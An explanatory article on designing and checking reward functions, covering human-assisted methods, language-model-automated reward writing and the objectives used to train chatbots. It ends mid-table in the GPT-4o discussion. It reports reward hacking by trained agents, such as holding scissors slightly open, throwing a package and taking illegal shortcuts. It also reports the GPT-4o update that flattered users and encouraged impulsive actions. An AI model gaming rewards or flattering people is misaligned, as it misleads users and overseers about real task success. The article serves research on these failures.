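Machine-checked proof is similar. A mathematician writes a statement in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker tests whether each step of a proposed proof follows from the rules. A reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else fully specifies the task of proving that statement. The checker doesn't need a list of all possible proofs, because the same rules apply to every proof.

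The objective in each case is complete only for the narrow task. A chess teacher may want games that a beginner can learn from, and a mathematician may want a proof that explains why a result is true. The formal statement may also fail to match the question the mathematician had in mind. For example, if its assumptions accidentally contradict each other, a correct checker will accept a proof of any conclusion.

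People may change an objective even when they already have a complete one, as nearly all the experts did in Hungry Thirsty. According to Roy, most reinforcement learning research uses established benchmarks with a ready-made reward function, and many researchers have never had to write one for a real application.

Whether a task is closed depends on both its rules and what the machine can do. A program that can only submit legal moves has to win by playing chess. If it can also edit the files that store the position or the result, a reward of 1 for a recorded win no longer describes what the designer wants.

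## Which methods expose a wrong reward before deployment?

Engineers can't foresee every situation a car will meet, but they can look for errors in its reward function instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. Researchers have tested three ways to do this, each with human participants. In independent design, the engineer writes a separate reward function for each test environment, and software infers a common one. In Assisted Reward Design, software chooses which environment the engineer should look at next. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviour matches a person's.

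### One reward function per environment

An engineer normally looks for one set of weights that works in every test environment. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, call this *joint design*. Changing the weights to fix one environment often breaks another, as happened with the lorry and the queue. In *independent design*, the engineer writes a separate reward function for each environment, and each function only has to work in its own environment.

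The separate reward functions may contradict each other. The software therefore treats each as evidence about the true reward, using the model of the designer from inverse reward design. If each choice depends only on the true reward and the environment in front of the engineer, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(w = w^* \mid \tilde{w}_{1:N}, \tilde{M}_{1:N}) \propto P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde{w}_i \mid w, \tilde{M}_i)$$

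Here $\tilde{w}_i$ stands for the weights the engineer wrote for environment $\tilde{M}_i$, and $P(w)$ is the prior.

Suppose the car loses 1 point for each second it waits, and ignore collisions. The lorry will block the lane for 600 seconds, and the queue will last 180. The engineer sets the penalty for crossing the line at 100 in the lorry scene, so the car goes round, and at 800 in the queue scene, so the car waits. Neither penalty works in the other scene. Suppose also that the true penalty is 100, 300 or 800 with equal prior probability, that the engineer could choose only from these three values, and that the engineer's reliability, $\beta$, is 0.01.

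| True line penalty | Chance of writing 100 for the lorry | Chance of writing 800 for the queue | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 31% |
| 300 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 55% |
| 800 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 14% |

The most probable penalty is 300, a value the engineer never wrote. Ratner and colleagues plan with the average of the posterior, which is about 308 here. With that penalty, the car goes round the lorry and waits in the queue. The posterior would also work with risk-averse planning.

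They tested the method on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Thirty participants set the weights for a robot crossing a grid, and 60 did so for a simulated seven-joint arm moving near a person and a vase. Everyone used both methods. They measured the time taken and the *regret* in new environments, which is the true reward lost by optimising the designed reward instead of the true one. Across the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret.

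Part of that improvement could have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from dividing up the work. To check, Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the jointly designed rewards. This lowered regret, but it remained significantly higher than with independent design, so dividing up the work helps in itself.

In further experiments on the grid, the advantage was smaller, averaging 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret, and it disappeared under some conditions.

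| What the researchers varied | Where independent design did better | Where the advantage faded |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant terrains present in each environment | 3 or 4 out of 5 | About equal with 2 or with all 5 |
| How many different weights give the right path in each environment | Many: significantly less regret | Few: the reduction in regret was not significant |
| Number of environments | Less regret overall, and a clear time saving with 5 | No significant time saving with 3, 7 or 9 |

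Dividing up the work doesn't make it simpler when every environment contains all five terrains, because the designer has to balance all the weights each time. When each environment contains only two, the trade-offs are easy under either method.

The participants also saw the desired path, which the researchers had computed from a hidden reward function, and only had to reproduce it, whereas an engineer has to decide what the right path is. The engineer also has to choose a few environments from a very large set, a problem that Ratner and colleagues left for later work.

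### Choosing the next environment to check

*Assisted Reward Design*, the method of He and Dragan, makes that choice. The software keeps a *belief*, a probability for each candidate reward function, and picks the environment in which the engineer's answer should narrow the belief most. It works as follows:

1. Begin with a few environments, or none, and treat all weights as equally likely.
2. Ask the engineer for weights. In joint mode they must work in every environment so far, and in independent mode only in the newest one.
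3. Update the belief, making weights more probable if the engineer's answer would lead to good behaviour under them. The software stores the belief as a sample of 500 sets of weights.
4. Draw 64 environments at random from the development set and estimate how much an answer in each would reduce the uncertainty.
5. Show the engineer the environment with the largest expected reduction, and go back to step 2.

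The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, written $H$, which is zero when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely. If $\mathcal{D}_i$ stands for the environments and answers so far, the expected reduction from environment $M$ is

$$f(M) = H[w \mid \mathcal{D}_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}}\big[ H[w \mid \mathcal{D}_i, M, \tilde{w}] \big]$$

where the average is over the answers $\tilde{w}$ that the engineer might give.

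For example, suppose the line penalty is equally likely to be 200, 300, 400 or 500, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. Also suppose the software can show the engineer queues of different lengths, and the engineer's answer reliably reveals whether the car should wait.

| Length of queue | Penalties under which the car waits | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | All four | 0 bits |
| 350 seconds | 400 and 500 | 1 bit |
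| 450 seconds | 500 | 0.81 bits |
| 550 seconds | None | 0 bits |

The software picks the 350-second queue. The engineer's current penalty, whichever of the four it is, has an even chance of making the car do the wrong thing there. This helps explain why the method tends to find edge cases even though it doesn't search for failures directly.

The method requires a lot of computation because the software has to plan a drive for each of the 500 sets of weights in each of the 64 environments. Those 32,000 plans take about four minutes when the computer runs hundreds at once, but would take about three and a half hours at the speed He and Dragan measured for single plans. The method would be impractical if every plan required training a new policy by reinforcement learning, a problem they leave open.

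The test used a simulated car that had to move into the left lane of a three-lane motorway, where there were also two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward function had six weights. The development set contained 274,000 arrangements of the cars and cones, and the deployment set contained 91,000.

In the first experiment, a program with a known true reward simulated the engineer and gave noisy answers over nine rounds. The method led to less regret than showing random environments or the most difficult ones, in both joint and independent mode. But the program made the kind of random errors that the belief update assumes, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the method would work with engineers who repeat the same mistake.

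In the second experiment, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' institution had ten minutes to learn the features, then designed rewards in four rounds under each of the three ways of choosing environments. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violation: driving too fast, driving too slowly, uncomfortable acceleration or steering, hitting a car, hitting an obstacle, leaving the road, and entering the wrong lane. Rewards designed with the new method led to the fewest violations on average in the deployment set.

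### Why difficult scenes and rule violations are not enough

An engineer might expect crowded scenes to reveal the most errors. The comparison method in these experiments ranked environments by a simple formula:

$$\text{difficulty} = \sum_i \frac{1}{d_i} + \sum_j \frac{1}{e_j}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to each of the other cars and $e_j$ the distance to each cone. If all four are 10 metres away, the difficulty is 0.4, and at 40 metres it is 0.1.

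The formula doesn't include the reward function, so revising the weights doesn't change its ranking. According to He and Dragan, it kept selecting similar crowded scenes that the car already handled properly, probably because earlier revisions had dealt with them. Their own method found a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward led to a crash.

Engineers can also search for environments where the car breaks the most rules, a method that He and Dragan describe as common in industry. This search does depend on the current reward, but it finds only failures that somebody has already defined. If a collision is defined as coming within 2 metres of another car, passing at 2.1 metres counts as zero violations, the same as passing at 10 metres. Tailgating broke none of the seven rules. Several of the environments that the experts rated most strongly as edge cases involved no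 violations, and in three of these the car narrowly avoided a collision.

A violation count can also be too strict. Slamming on the brakes is uncomfortable, but it is the right response to an accident ahead.

He and Dragan had to use the violation count to judge the experts' final rewards, so that result has the same limitation. It shows that crude failures became rarer, but not whether near misses did too.

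### Scenes the software cannot generate

Assisted Reward Design searches only the environments in its development set. He and Dragan acknowledge that it works best when that set includes everything the system will meet after release, and that otherwise the robot can still fail in ways nobody anticipated. Their test favoured the method because the deployment scenes had the same cars and cones as the development set, in a narrower range of positions. It doesn't show how the method would handle conditions missing from the simulator, such as snow.

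The search can miss even an environment that is in the set. If 100 of the 274,000 arrangements would reveal a particular error, a random draw of 64 has only about a 2.3% chance of including at least one of them.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random draw with a search over the environment's settings. For a delivery robot, the software might change a path from grass to gravel, plan routes under several candidate rewards, and ask the user which of two routes is better. It then predicts which other settings would be more informative, based on the results so far. The search makes better use of the simulator, but somebody still has to decide which settings can change.

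Sometimes an environment already used for testing can still reveal a mistake in the reward. In an example from Mindermann and colleagues, a traveller's tests did not show that she had left out the penalty for overnight flights. Their method asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but choosing the second function shows that she dislikes flying overnight. Mindermann and colleagues tested the method only with simulated designers.

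Designers can also ask about outcomes without generating an environment. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) build questions from imagined feature totals. For pandemic lockdown rules, a question might be whether few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown are better than more cases under looser rules. Some imagined combinations may be physically impossible, but the answers still help to set the weights. However, the questions can cover only features already on the list, so a designer who never thought of lava will not be asked about it.

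Assisted Reward Design lets the engineer add a feature partway through. The software then uses all the earlier answers to recalculate its belief, with one more weight to infer. This would help with a breakdown and a queue of the same length, where no single penalty for crossing the line is right for both. The engineer still has to recognise that a feature is missing.

### Comparing two rankings

An engineer can also check a reward function without planning or training anything new. A person ranks a fixed set of runs once, and software calculates the return of each run under any reward function the engineer proposes. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measures how well the two rankings agree:

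$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties, so it runs from −1 to 1.

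Take Knox's example again, with a reward of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash.

| Behaviour | Return | Reward function's ranking | Person's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful drive | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Crash on one trip in ten | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

There are six pairs and no ties. The rankings differ only on whether staying parked is better than crashing on one trip in ten, so the coefficient is $(5 - 1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

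If the engineer now raises the crash penalty to 100, a car that crashes on one trip in ten averages −1, the two rankings agree, and the coefficient rises to 1. But a car that crashes on one trip in twenty would average 4.5, which is still more than a parked car gets. The person never ranked that car, so the error doesn't affect the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the runs must be diverse for this reason, and suggest taking them from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In Hungry Thirsty, the coefficients from 12 well-chosen runs correlated highly with those from 1,200.

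Engineers can add potential-based shaping to help the learner without changing the coefficient, provided the runs in each pair start from the same state and go on indefinitely. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number also leaves the coefficient unchanged.

In the first user study, 11 practitioners of reinforcement learning chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They were given a ranking of 12 runs that was presented as a domain expert's, but the researchers had computed it from the task's own score. Participants chose the better reward 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions and the ranked runs, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. They were also faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the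 measured times did not include the time an expert would need to rank the runs.

Choosing between two finished reward functions is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips, the expert's preferred clip in each pair, and the returns under their current weights. Six also saw the coefficient each time they changed a weight. The researchers then trained agents on the final reward functions.

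Agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts with rewards from the six participants who saw the coefficient, and in 20% with rewards from the other five. The groups were small and the results varied widely. In the group without the coefficient, the standard error was 20 percentage points. With five people, that means one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four hardly ever did. Participants who saw the coefficient reported about 30% less mental workload, but they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

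Because tuning was still laborious, the same researchers also used software to find weights that maximised a smooth version of the coefficient, based on 148 preferences from one member of the team. The resulting agents landed on the pad in 70% of attempts, compared with 100% for agents trained with the game's standard reward function.

### What people without training can specify

All these methods need a person who can write down or recognise what they want. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested whether people outside the field can do this. Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving taxi. They had to specify each behaviour both as a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) and as a reward function (points for taking certain actions when certain facts are true).

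The researchers expected goals to be easier than reward functions, but only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the reward functions. Many participants had included facts that were true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot had put it down by the end. When new videos showed more clearly which facts had stopped being true, five other participants got 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards right. In a third version, where points depended only on the facts and not on the robot's actions, 67% of each were correct.

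A separate group of 15 did much better at predicting behaviour. They were given a correct specification and three videos, and picked the matching video 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. These figures are not directly comparable with the first group's results, because guessing would have given 33% and recognising one of three videos is simpler than filling in a table of numbers. Still, they give some reason to ask non-experts to judge behaviour rather than write rewards. The first group also strongly preferred goals, which took them a little over half as long to write as rewards.

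These tasks were very easy by the standards of reward design. Nothing happened at random, the agents couldn't get stuck in loops, and each task had only six or seven facts. Hungry Thirsty also has few facts, but its loops and random thirst led many experts to write faulty rewards.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives non-experts more guidance. Its process starts from a plain description of the task, helps the user turn the task's objectives into measurable outcomes, and selects some of these as the terms of the reward. The user then states which outcomes they prefer, and the process keeps only the reward weights consistent with all of these preferences.

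### Tests on physical robots

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested independent design, Assisted Reward Design or the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient on a physical robot. Related methods have come closer to such a test. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), software learned how a kitchen robot should carry a knife near a cat and a stove, using ten questions aimed at whichever part of the reward was underspecified. A physical robot arm then carried out the best-scoring movements, kept clear of the cat and the stove, and pointed the knife away from the cat.

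However, all the learning took place in simulation, with a box in place of the cat. Tests on the real arm confirmed that the chosen movements looked sensible but played no part in finding errors. The software also selected its questions from a fixed collection of simulated movements, few of which avoided both the cat and the stove, so it had few chances to learn how to balance the two.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents software that learns a reward function from a person's demonstrations and detects which features the demonstrations give too little information about. It then names those features in plain language and requests demonstrations that cover them. This recovered the intended reward significantly better than random requests or passively collecting more demonstrations. The user study included a real robot arm.

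Engineers can also check a reward function against the robot's existing behaviour before training begins. *CriticHack* (2026) does this for rewards that a program learns from images. The engineer scores every run of the untrained policy and compares the average for a known failure, such as handling the wrong object, with the average for all runs. If the failure scores above average, training is likely to make it more common. The check predicted correctly in nine simulated studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. On real camera images, one learned reward gave wrong-object failures 0.59 and all trials an average of 0.10, so the check predicts that training would make those failures more common. On a real robot, a person has to watch the videos and label each outcome, which is practical for one set of runs but not for the 5,040 runs that full training involves.

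## Can language models take over the writing and revising of rewards?

A language model such as GPT-4 can write the code for a reward function from a description of the task and revise it after seeing the results of training. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to automate the whole revision loop. In simulation, the generated rewards often lead to higher scores than rewards written by experts, but people still have to decide what the score measures.

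### One round of the automated loop

Most later systems build on the one that Ma, Liang and colleagues presented in *Eureka* (2023). Eureka starts from a description of the task in words, the simulator's source code without its reward function, and a task metric that can score any trained policy. One round has four steps:

1. The language model writes a batch of reward functions as Python code, each combining several named terms.
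2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each one.
3. The task metric scores the policies, and Eureka keeps the reward function that produced the best one.
4. The language model receives that reward function, its score, and the value of each term at intervals during training. It then writes the next batch.

This is the search problem that Singh and colleagues described, except that a language model proposes candidate rewards instead of a program trying all 3,240.

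*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of Eureka on a task where a simulated robot arm has to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions from the same description, and all eight passed the check for coding errors. After a million training steps on each, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst 0%, so a designer who trained only one of them could have ended up with a policy that never worked. Eureka kept the best reward function, which had separate terms for reaching the button and pressing it, and the model used the record of those terms to revise it.

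When Ma, Liang and colleagues withheld the record of separate reward terms and gave the model only the task metric, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%. The model can see from a low score that a reward function failed, but not which term to change.

Eureka's rewards beat human-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The human rewards were written by the researchers who had designed the tasks, and the training settings favoured these rewards because earlier researchers had tuned the settings to suit them. But Eureka could try up to 400 candidates per task (five searches of five rounds, with 16 candidates per round), and the comparison used the same metric that had guided its search. The result is strong evidence that Eureka can raise a given metric, but not that the metric was the right one.

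Eureka also improved on human-written rewards when it started from them, even poor ones. Ma, Liang and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. This fits the results from Hungry Thirsty, where most participants ranked the four conditions before choosing numbers, yet many of their rewards failed.

Revision doesn't always help. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested Eureka on ten robot-arm tasks, with 16 candidates per task generated either in one round or over several. The number of rounds made little difference on seven tasks. On three harder ones, a single round did worst, so feedback from earlier attempts was useful there.

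### Scoring with a metric or with a model that judges images

Eureka is a *supervised* method, meaning it uses the task metric during the search. An *unsupervised* method has no access to the metric, so it needs another way to compare policies. Usually, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, evaluates frames from a video of each policy.

A metric can miss much of what the designer asked for. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which a simulated humanoid must walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact with it and gently push it to a target. Eureka's policy threw the package. The metric checks only whether the task's goal has been reached, so it counted the throw as a success and gave Eureka no signal to revise the reward.

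Their own system, RDA, uses a vision-language model to divide the instruction into subtasks and score each from 0 to 1, with a written reason. RDA keeps the reward function with the highest average and uses the reasons to revise it. Here is how the two approaches might score two policies, with invented numbers:

| Policy | Walk to package | Stand behind it | Keep contact | Reach target | RDA's average | Success metric |
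|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the package onto the target | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Pushes it gently but stops just short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0 |

The throw scores higher on the success metric, while the push scores higher on RDA. Ranking the push higher is right if the package contains glass, but perhaps not if it contains a blanket that somebody needs urgently. Averaging the subtasks weights them equally, which is also a choice about the objective.

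Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. Its success rates were similar to Eureka's, and its humanoid policies followed the instructions better than Eureka's did. However, GPT-4.1 rated how well the policies followed the instructions, and GPT-5 had judged the videos during the search. Both are OpenAI models, and if both miss the same fault, the results won't show it. The researchers also had to write the humanoid instructions themselves because the benchmark doesn't include any.

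### Which parts of the loop help

Each of these systems has its own code, language model and training method, so their published results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that implements 14 published methods in one program. The researchers compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards for all six. Five trained 40 policies per search, while the sixth, CARD, trained only four.

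A method called REvolve, which keeps several groups of reward functions and combines the better ones, did best overall, although RDA beat it on the humanoid tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest.

The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, by adding each one to the methods where it applied. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of the policy from the point in training when its own reward was highest
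- summarising the feedback for the language model
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work
- scoring candidates by task success

About one in 30 useless choices would look helpful by chance at the usual 95% level, so even this short list may include a choice that doesn't help. Several of the researchers' own ideas had no clear effect. Scoring by task success differs from the other three because it gives the search better information about what people want.

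The team no longer revised individual rewards by hand, but it still improved RDA, the program that wrote them, by trial and error. It tried 24 configurations on four tasks and settled on a version with five additions. It also made a supervised version that replaced the image judge's rating with the *reference reward*, the reward function supplied with each benchmark. On the robot-arm tasks, this version used the benchmark's own success signal instead. The supervised version ranked first across the 21 tasks and the unsupervised one second.

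The revisions did not bring the generated rewards closer to the reference reward. The researchers measured distance in a way that ignores differences in scale and potential-based shaping. Across four methods and ten robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly from the first round to the last in one of the 40 combinations and rose in ten. Rewards closer to the reference also did not lead to noticeably better scores. The loop therefore seems to find rewards that help a particular algorithm learn, and it can succeed without producing a better statement of the task.

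### High scores for strange behaviour

To find out whether high scores meant good behaviour, two people rated 257 video clips of trained policies for completion (whether the robot did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task as the raters expected). Both raters were authors of the paper. They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Clips | Correlation of completion ratings with benchmark score |
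|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | A robot arm handles objects | 79 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | Simple bodies run, hop, swim, balance or reach | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | A robot arm helps a patient | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | A humanoid walks or crawls | 67 | 0.26 |

The lower figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for Assistax, for example, runs from 0 to 0.76. The two people's scores on clips they both rated correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness, so even these two colleagues often disagreed about what looked natural.

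The raters readily agreed about HumanoidBench. Its reference reward for walking combines upright posture, a speed close to one metre per second and low effort. The reward for crawling is similar but requires the robot to stay low and inside a tunnel. Of the 67 learned policies the raters assessed, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and they judged all nine unnatural.

To check whether the learning algorithm had just found bizarre policies, the researchers also programmed two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies. So the fault was in the reference reward, which people had written. There were only two raters, but most people would probably agree that hopping backwards isn't walking.

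The problem was less common elsewhere. Across all the benchmarks, the raters gave 75 clips high scores for completion and gave 11 of those (15%) very low scores for naturalness. The researchers chose clips to cover a wide range of scores, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often automated reward design goes wrong.

A strange gait may not matter, but some of the behaviour would have been dangerous. One Assistax policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward, yet it once pressed the simulated patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored poorly on Assistax's separate reward based on human preferences, which could have served as a warning, but the main score didn't include that reward.

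A video might not have revealed the problem. On Assistax, the raters' completion scores averaged 0.45, while the benchmark's averaged 0.24, partly because the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching its target. The model that judged images for RDA saw only 20 frames from each run, or one every 50 steps in a run of 1,000, so it could easily miss a brief impact.

The image judge was also less reliable for good policies. For high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. An unsupervised search may therefore stop improving once most of its candidates are fairly good. But some of these differences may be due to mistakes in the benchmark, since a low rating for backward hopping is correct even when it differs from the benchmark score.

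### A racing agent without a given metric

Researchers at Sony AI tested automated reward design on Gran Turismo 7, a commercial racing game (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*). They compared the results with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent whose reward function had been refined over time by reinforcement learning experts and game designers. They gave their system a description of the controls and measurements available in the game and the instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", but no task metric during the search.

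In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and the system trained agents on five of them. A vision-language model used video and data from the game to compare every pair of agents, and the system ranked the agents from these comparisons. One of the researchers then watched the top-ranked agent and wrote feedback for the next round.

The system used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to choose which five rewards to train, with the model's preferences from earlier rounds in place of a person's ranking. This filter probably contributed little, because it began to predict the judge's later preferences reliably only after about 100 comparisons, and each search collected at most 40.

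The researchers ran ten complete searches for each version of the system and tested the final agents in races against 19 computer-controlled cars:

| Version | Agents that met the driving standards | Agents that finished higher than GT Sophy on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, with human feedback | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human feedback | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
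| Ten rewards per round, with a language model's feedback | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A few comments from a person greatly improved the results. Without those comments, most of the final agents spent too much time hitting other cars or driving off the track.

The system could search without a metric, but the researchers needed one to evaluate the results. They measured how long each agent spent in contact with other cars and how long it spent off the course. The second measure was necessary because some agents had gained places by taking illegal shortcuts. For each measure, they trained GT Sophy five times and used the worst result as the limit. The standard for good sportsmanship therefore came from an agent trained on a human-designed reward.

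They also compared the vision-language model with ten people who knew the game. It agreed with them on 74% of pairs when it had both video and game data, and on 63% when it had only video. The people agreed with one another on 79%. The game data supplied information that the model couldn't reliably get from the images, which supports BIRD's recommendation to give models that judge from images measurements such as speed or contact force.

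This is good evidence that an industrial research team can replace much of the work of writing a complex reward, but the tests used only one car on one track, so it doesn't show whether the same is true in ordinary product development. The process also took a lot of computing time. Full training of GT Sophy takes about ten days on a graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. At that rate, the 20 shorter training runs in one search would need about 40 days of machine time, though several can run at once.

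### How often generated rewards invite hacking

*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) compares Eureka with URDP by counting two kinds of fault in the rewards each system generated for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. URDP, the later system, combines a language model with a statistical search for good weights.

| Fault | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| The agent earns a high reward but fails the task | 10.4% | 4.7% |
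| The agent learns almost nothing, and both reward and success stay near zero | 21.2% | 12.6% |

The first row covers reward hacking. In one example, a robot had to open a pair of scissors, and the language model included a reward for how open they were. The robot held them slightly open and kept collecting the reward without finishing the task.

These figures come from researchers presenting a rival method, so an independent count would be useful. They also cover all the reward functions generated, not just those a search would finally choose. At a rate of 10.4%, a batch of 16 candidates would contain one or two that are prone to reward hacking. Eureka would normally discard these because it selects reward functions by how well the trained agent does the task.

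The count therefore covers the kind of reward hacking that Eureka detects best. It excludes the humanoid that threw the package, because that policy succeeded according to the metric. The rate of behaviour that satisfies the metric but not the designer could be higher or lower than 10.4%.

The rival method is meant to exclude bad terms before training begins. Yang and colleagues trained policies with many different reward weights on 14 tasks and used the results to estimate which terms contribute to success. A language model then used these estimates to write rewards for six new tasks without revising them, and the trained policies reached an average success rate of 85%. With the language model's own guesses in place of the estimates, the average was 9%. The method still depends on experience, which is gathered in advance from 4,200 training runs scored by the task metrics.

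### What people still have to specify

Automation lets a team try dozens of reward functions without writing each one by hand. The main burden is now the computing time for training. For HumanoidBench, each search took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor, calculated from BIRD's reported total.

Someone still has to choose the metric, and Ma, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may not match what people want. In one test, they replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. The resulting policy was slightly slower, but its gait was safer and more stable. A large majority of 20 people preferred it to the policy from the original search. The original metric did not measure that difference, so more rounds of the same search would not have selected for the better gait.

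Unsupervised methods depend on the task description and on what the judge is shown. The BIRD team found that some of their task descriptions were inaccurate and that some camera views hid the result of the task. The image judge had scored the obscured clips anyway, and the team discovered the camera problem only when people inspected the clips. They then rendered those clips again. The team expects stronger search methods to widen the gap between high scores and natural behaviour unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

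Faster revision also doesn't make the test environments more varied. Eureka, RDA and the Gran Turismo system all evaluate policies in the simulator they use for training. If that simulator has no lava, neither the metric nor the image judge can reveal a missing penalty for lava, however many reward functions the language model writes.

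## How are the objectives of language models revised, and what has slipped through?

An engineer can measure whether a robot hand has opened a pair of scissors, but nobody has a metric for how good an answer about grief or a business plan is. Companies that train language models therefore combine several partial objectives. They train *reward models* on people's preferences, run automatic checks such as unit tests, grade answers against rubrics, and write documents that describe how the model should behave.

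OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it to imitate ideal responses. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and an algorithm makes the higher-rated ones more likely. OpenAI doesn't publish the formula that combines the signals, but it says the choice of signals and their relative weights shapes the model's behaviour. The designer of a self-driving car must likewise decide how to weight progress, comfort and safety.

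| Objective | What changes in a revision | Who makes the change | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | The comparisons it learns from, and its weight | The training team, with paid raters or users | New comparisons and user ratings |
| Automatic check | The tests and the environment they run in | Engineers | Runs that passed without doing the task |
| Rubric | The criteria, their weights and the grader | Developers and subject experts | High-scoring answers that people dislike |
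| Written document | Rules, examples and priorities | Staff from many departments | Public feedback, failures in use and new products |

### Reward models trained on preferences

A reward model is usually a language model that engineers have adapted to produce a single number for a prompt and a response. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the numbers to fit their choices. The usual formula is

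$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If response A has a reward 2 points higher than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this method to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. However, the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so the reward model learned from conflicting judgments.

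Developers can revise a reward model by collecting comparisons of the newest model's answers, which may have faults that older models' answers didn't. They can also add a signal from other people, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it began to train on ratings from ChatGPT's users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released several updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, one of the main models in ChatGPT, before the April update. For each update, the company tests many small changes separately and then combines them. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One of these changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

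The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning excessively agreeable. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also made the problem worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

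An example with invented scores shows how two harmless changes can cause this. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can either answer frankly or flatter them.

| Response | Primary signal | User approval | Total with 20% weight on approval | Total with 40% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
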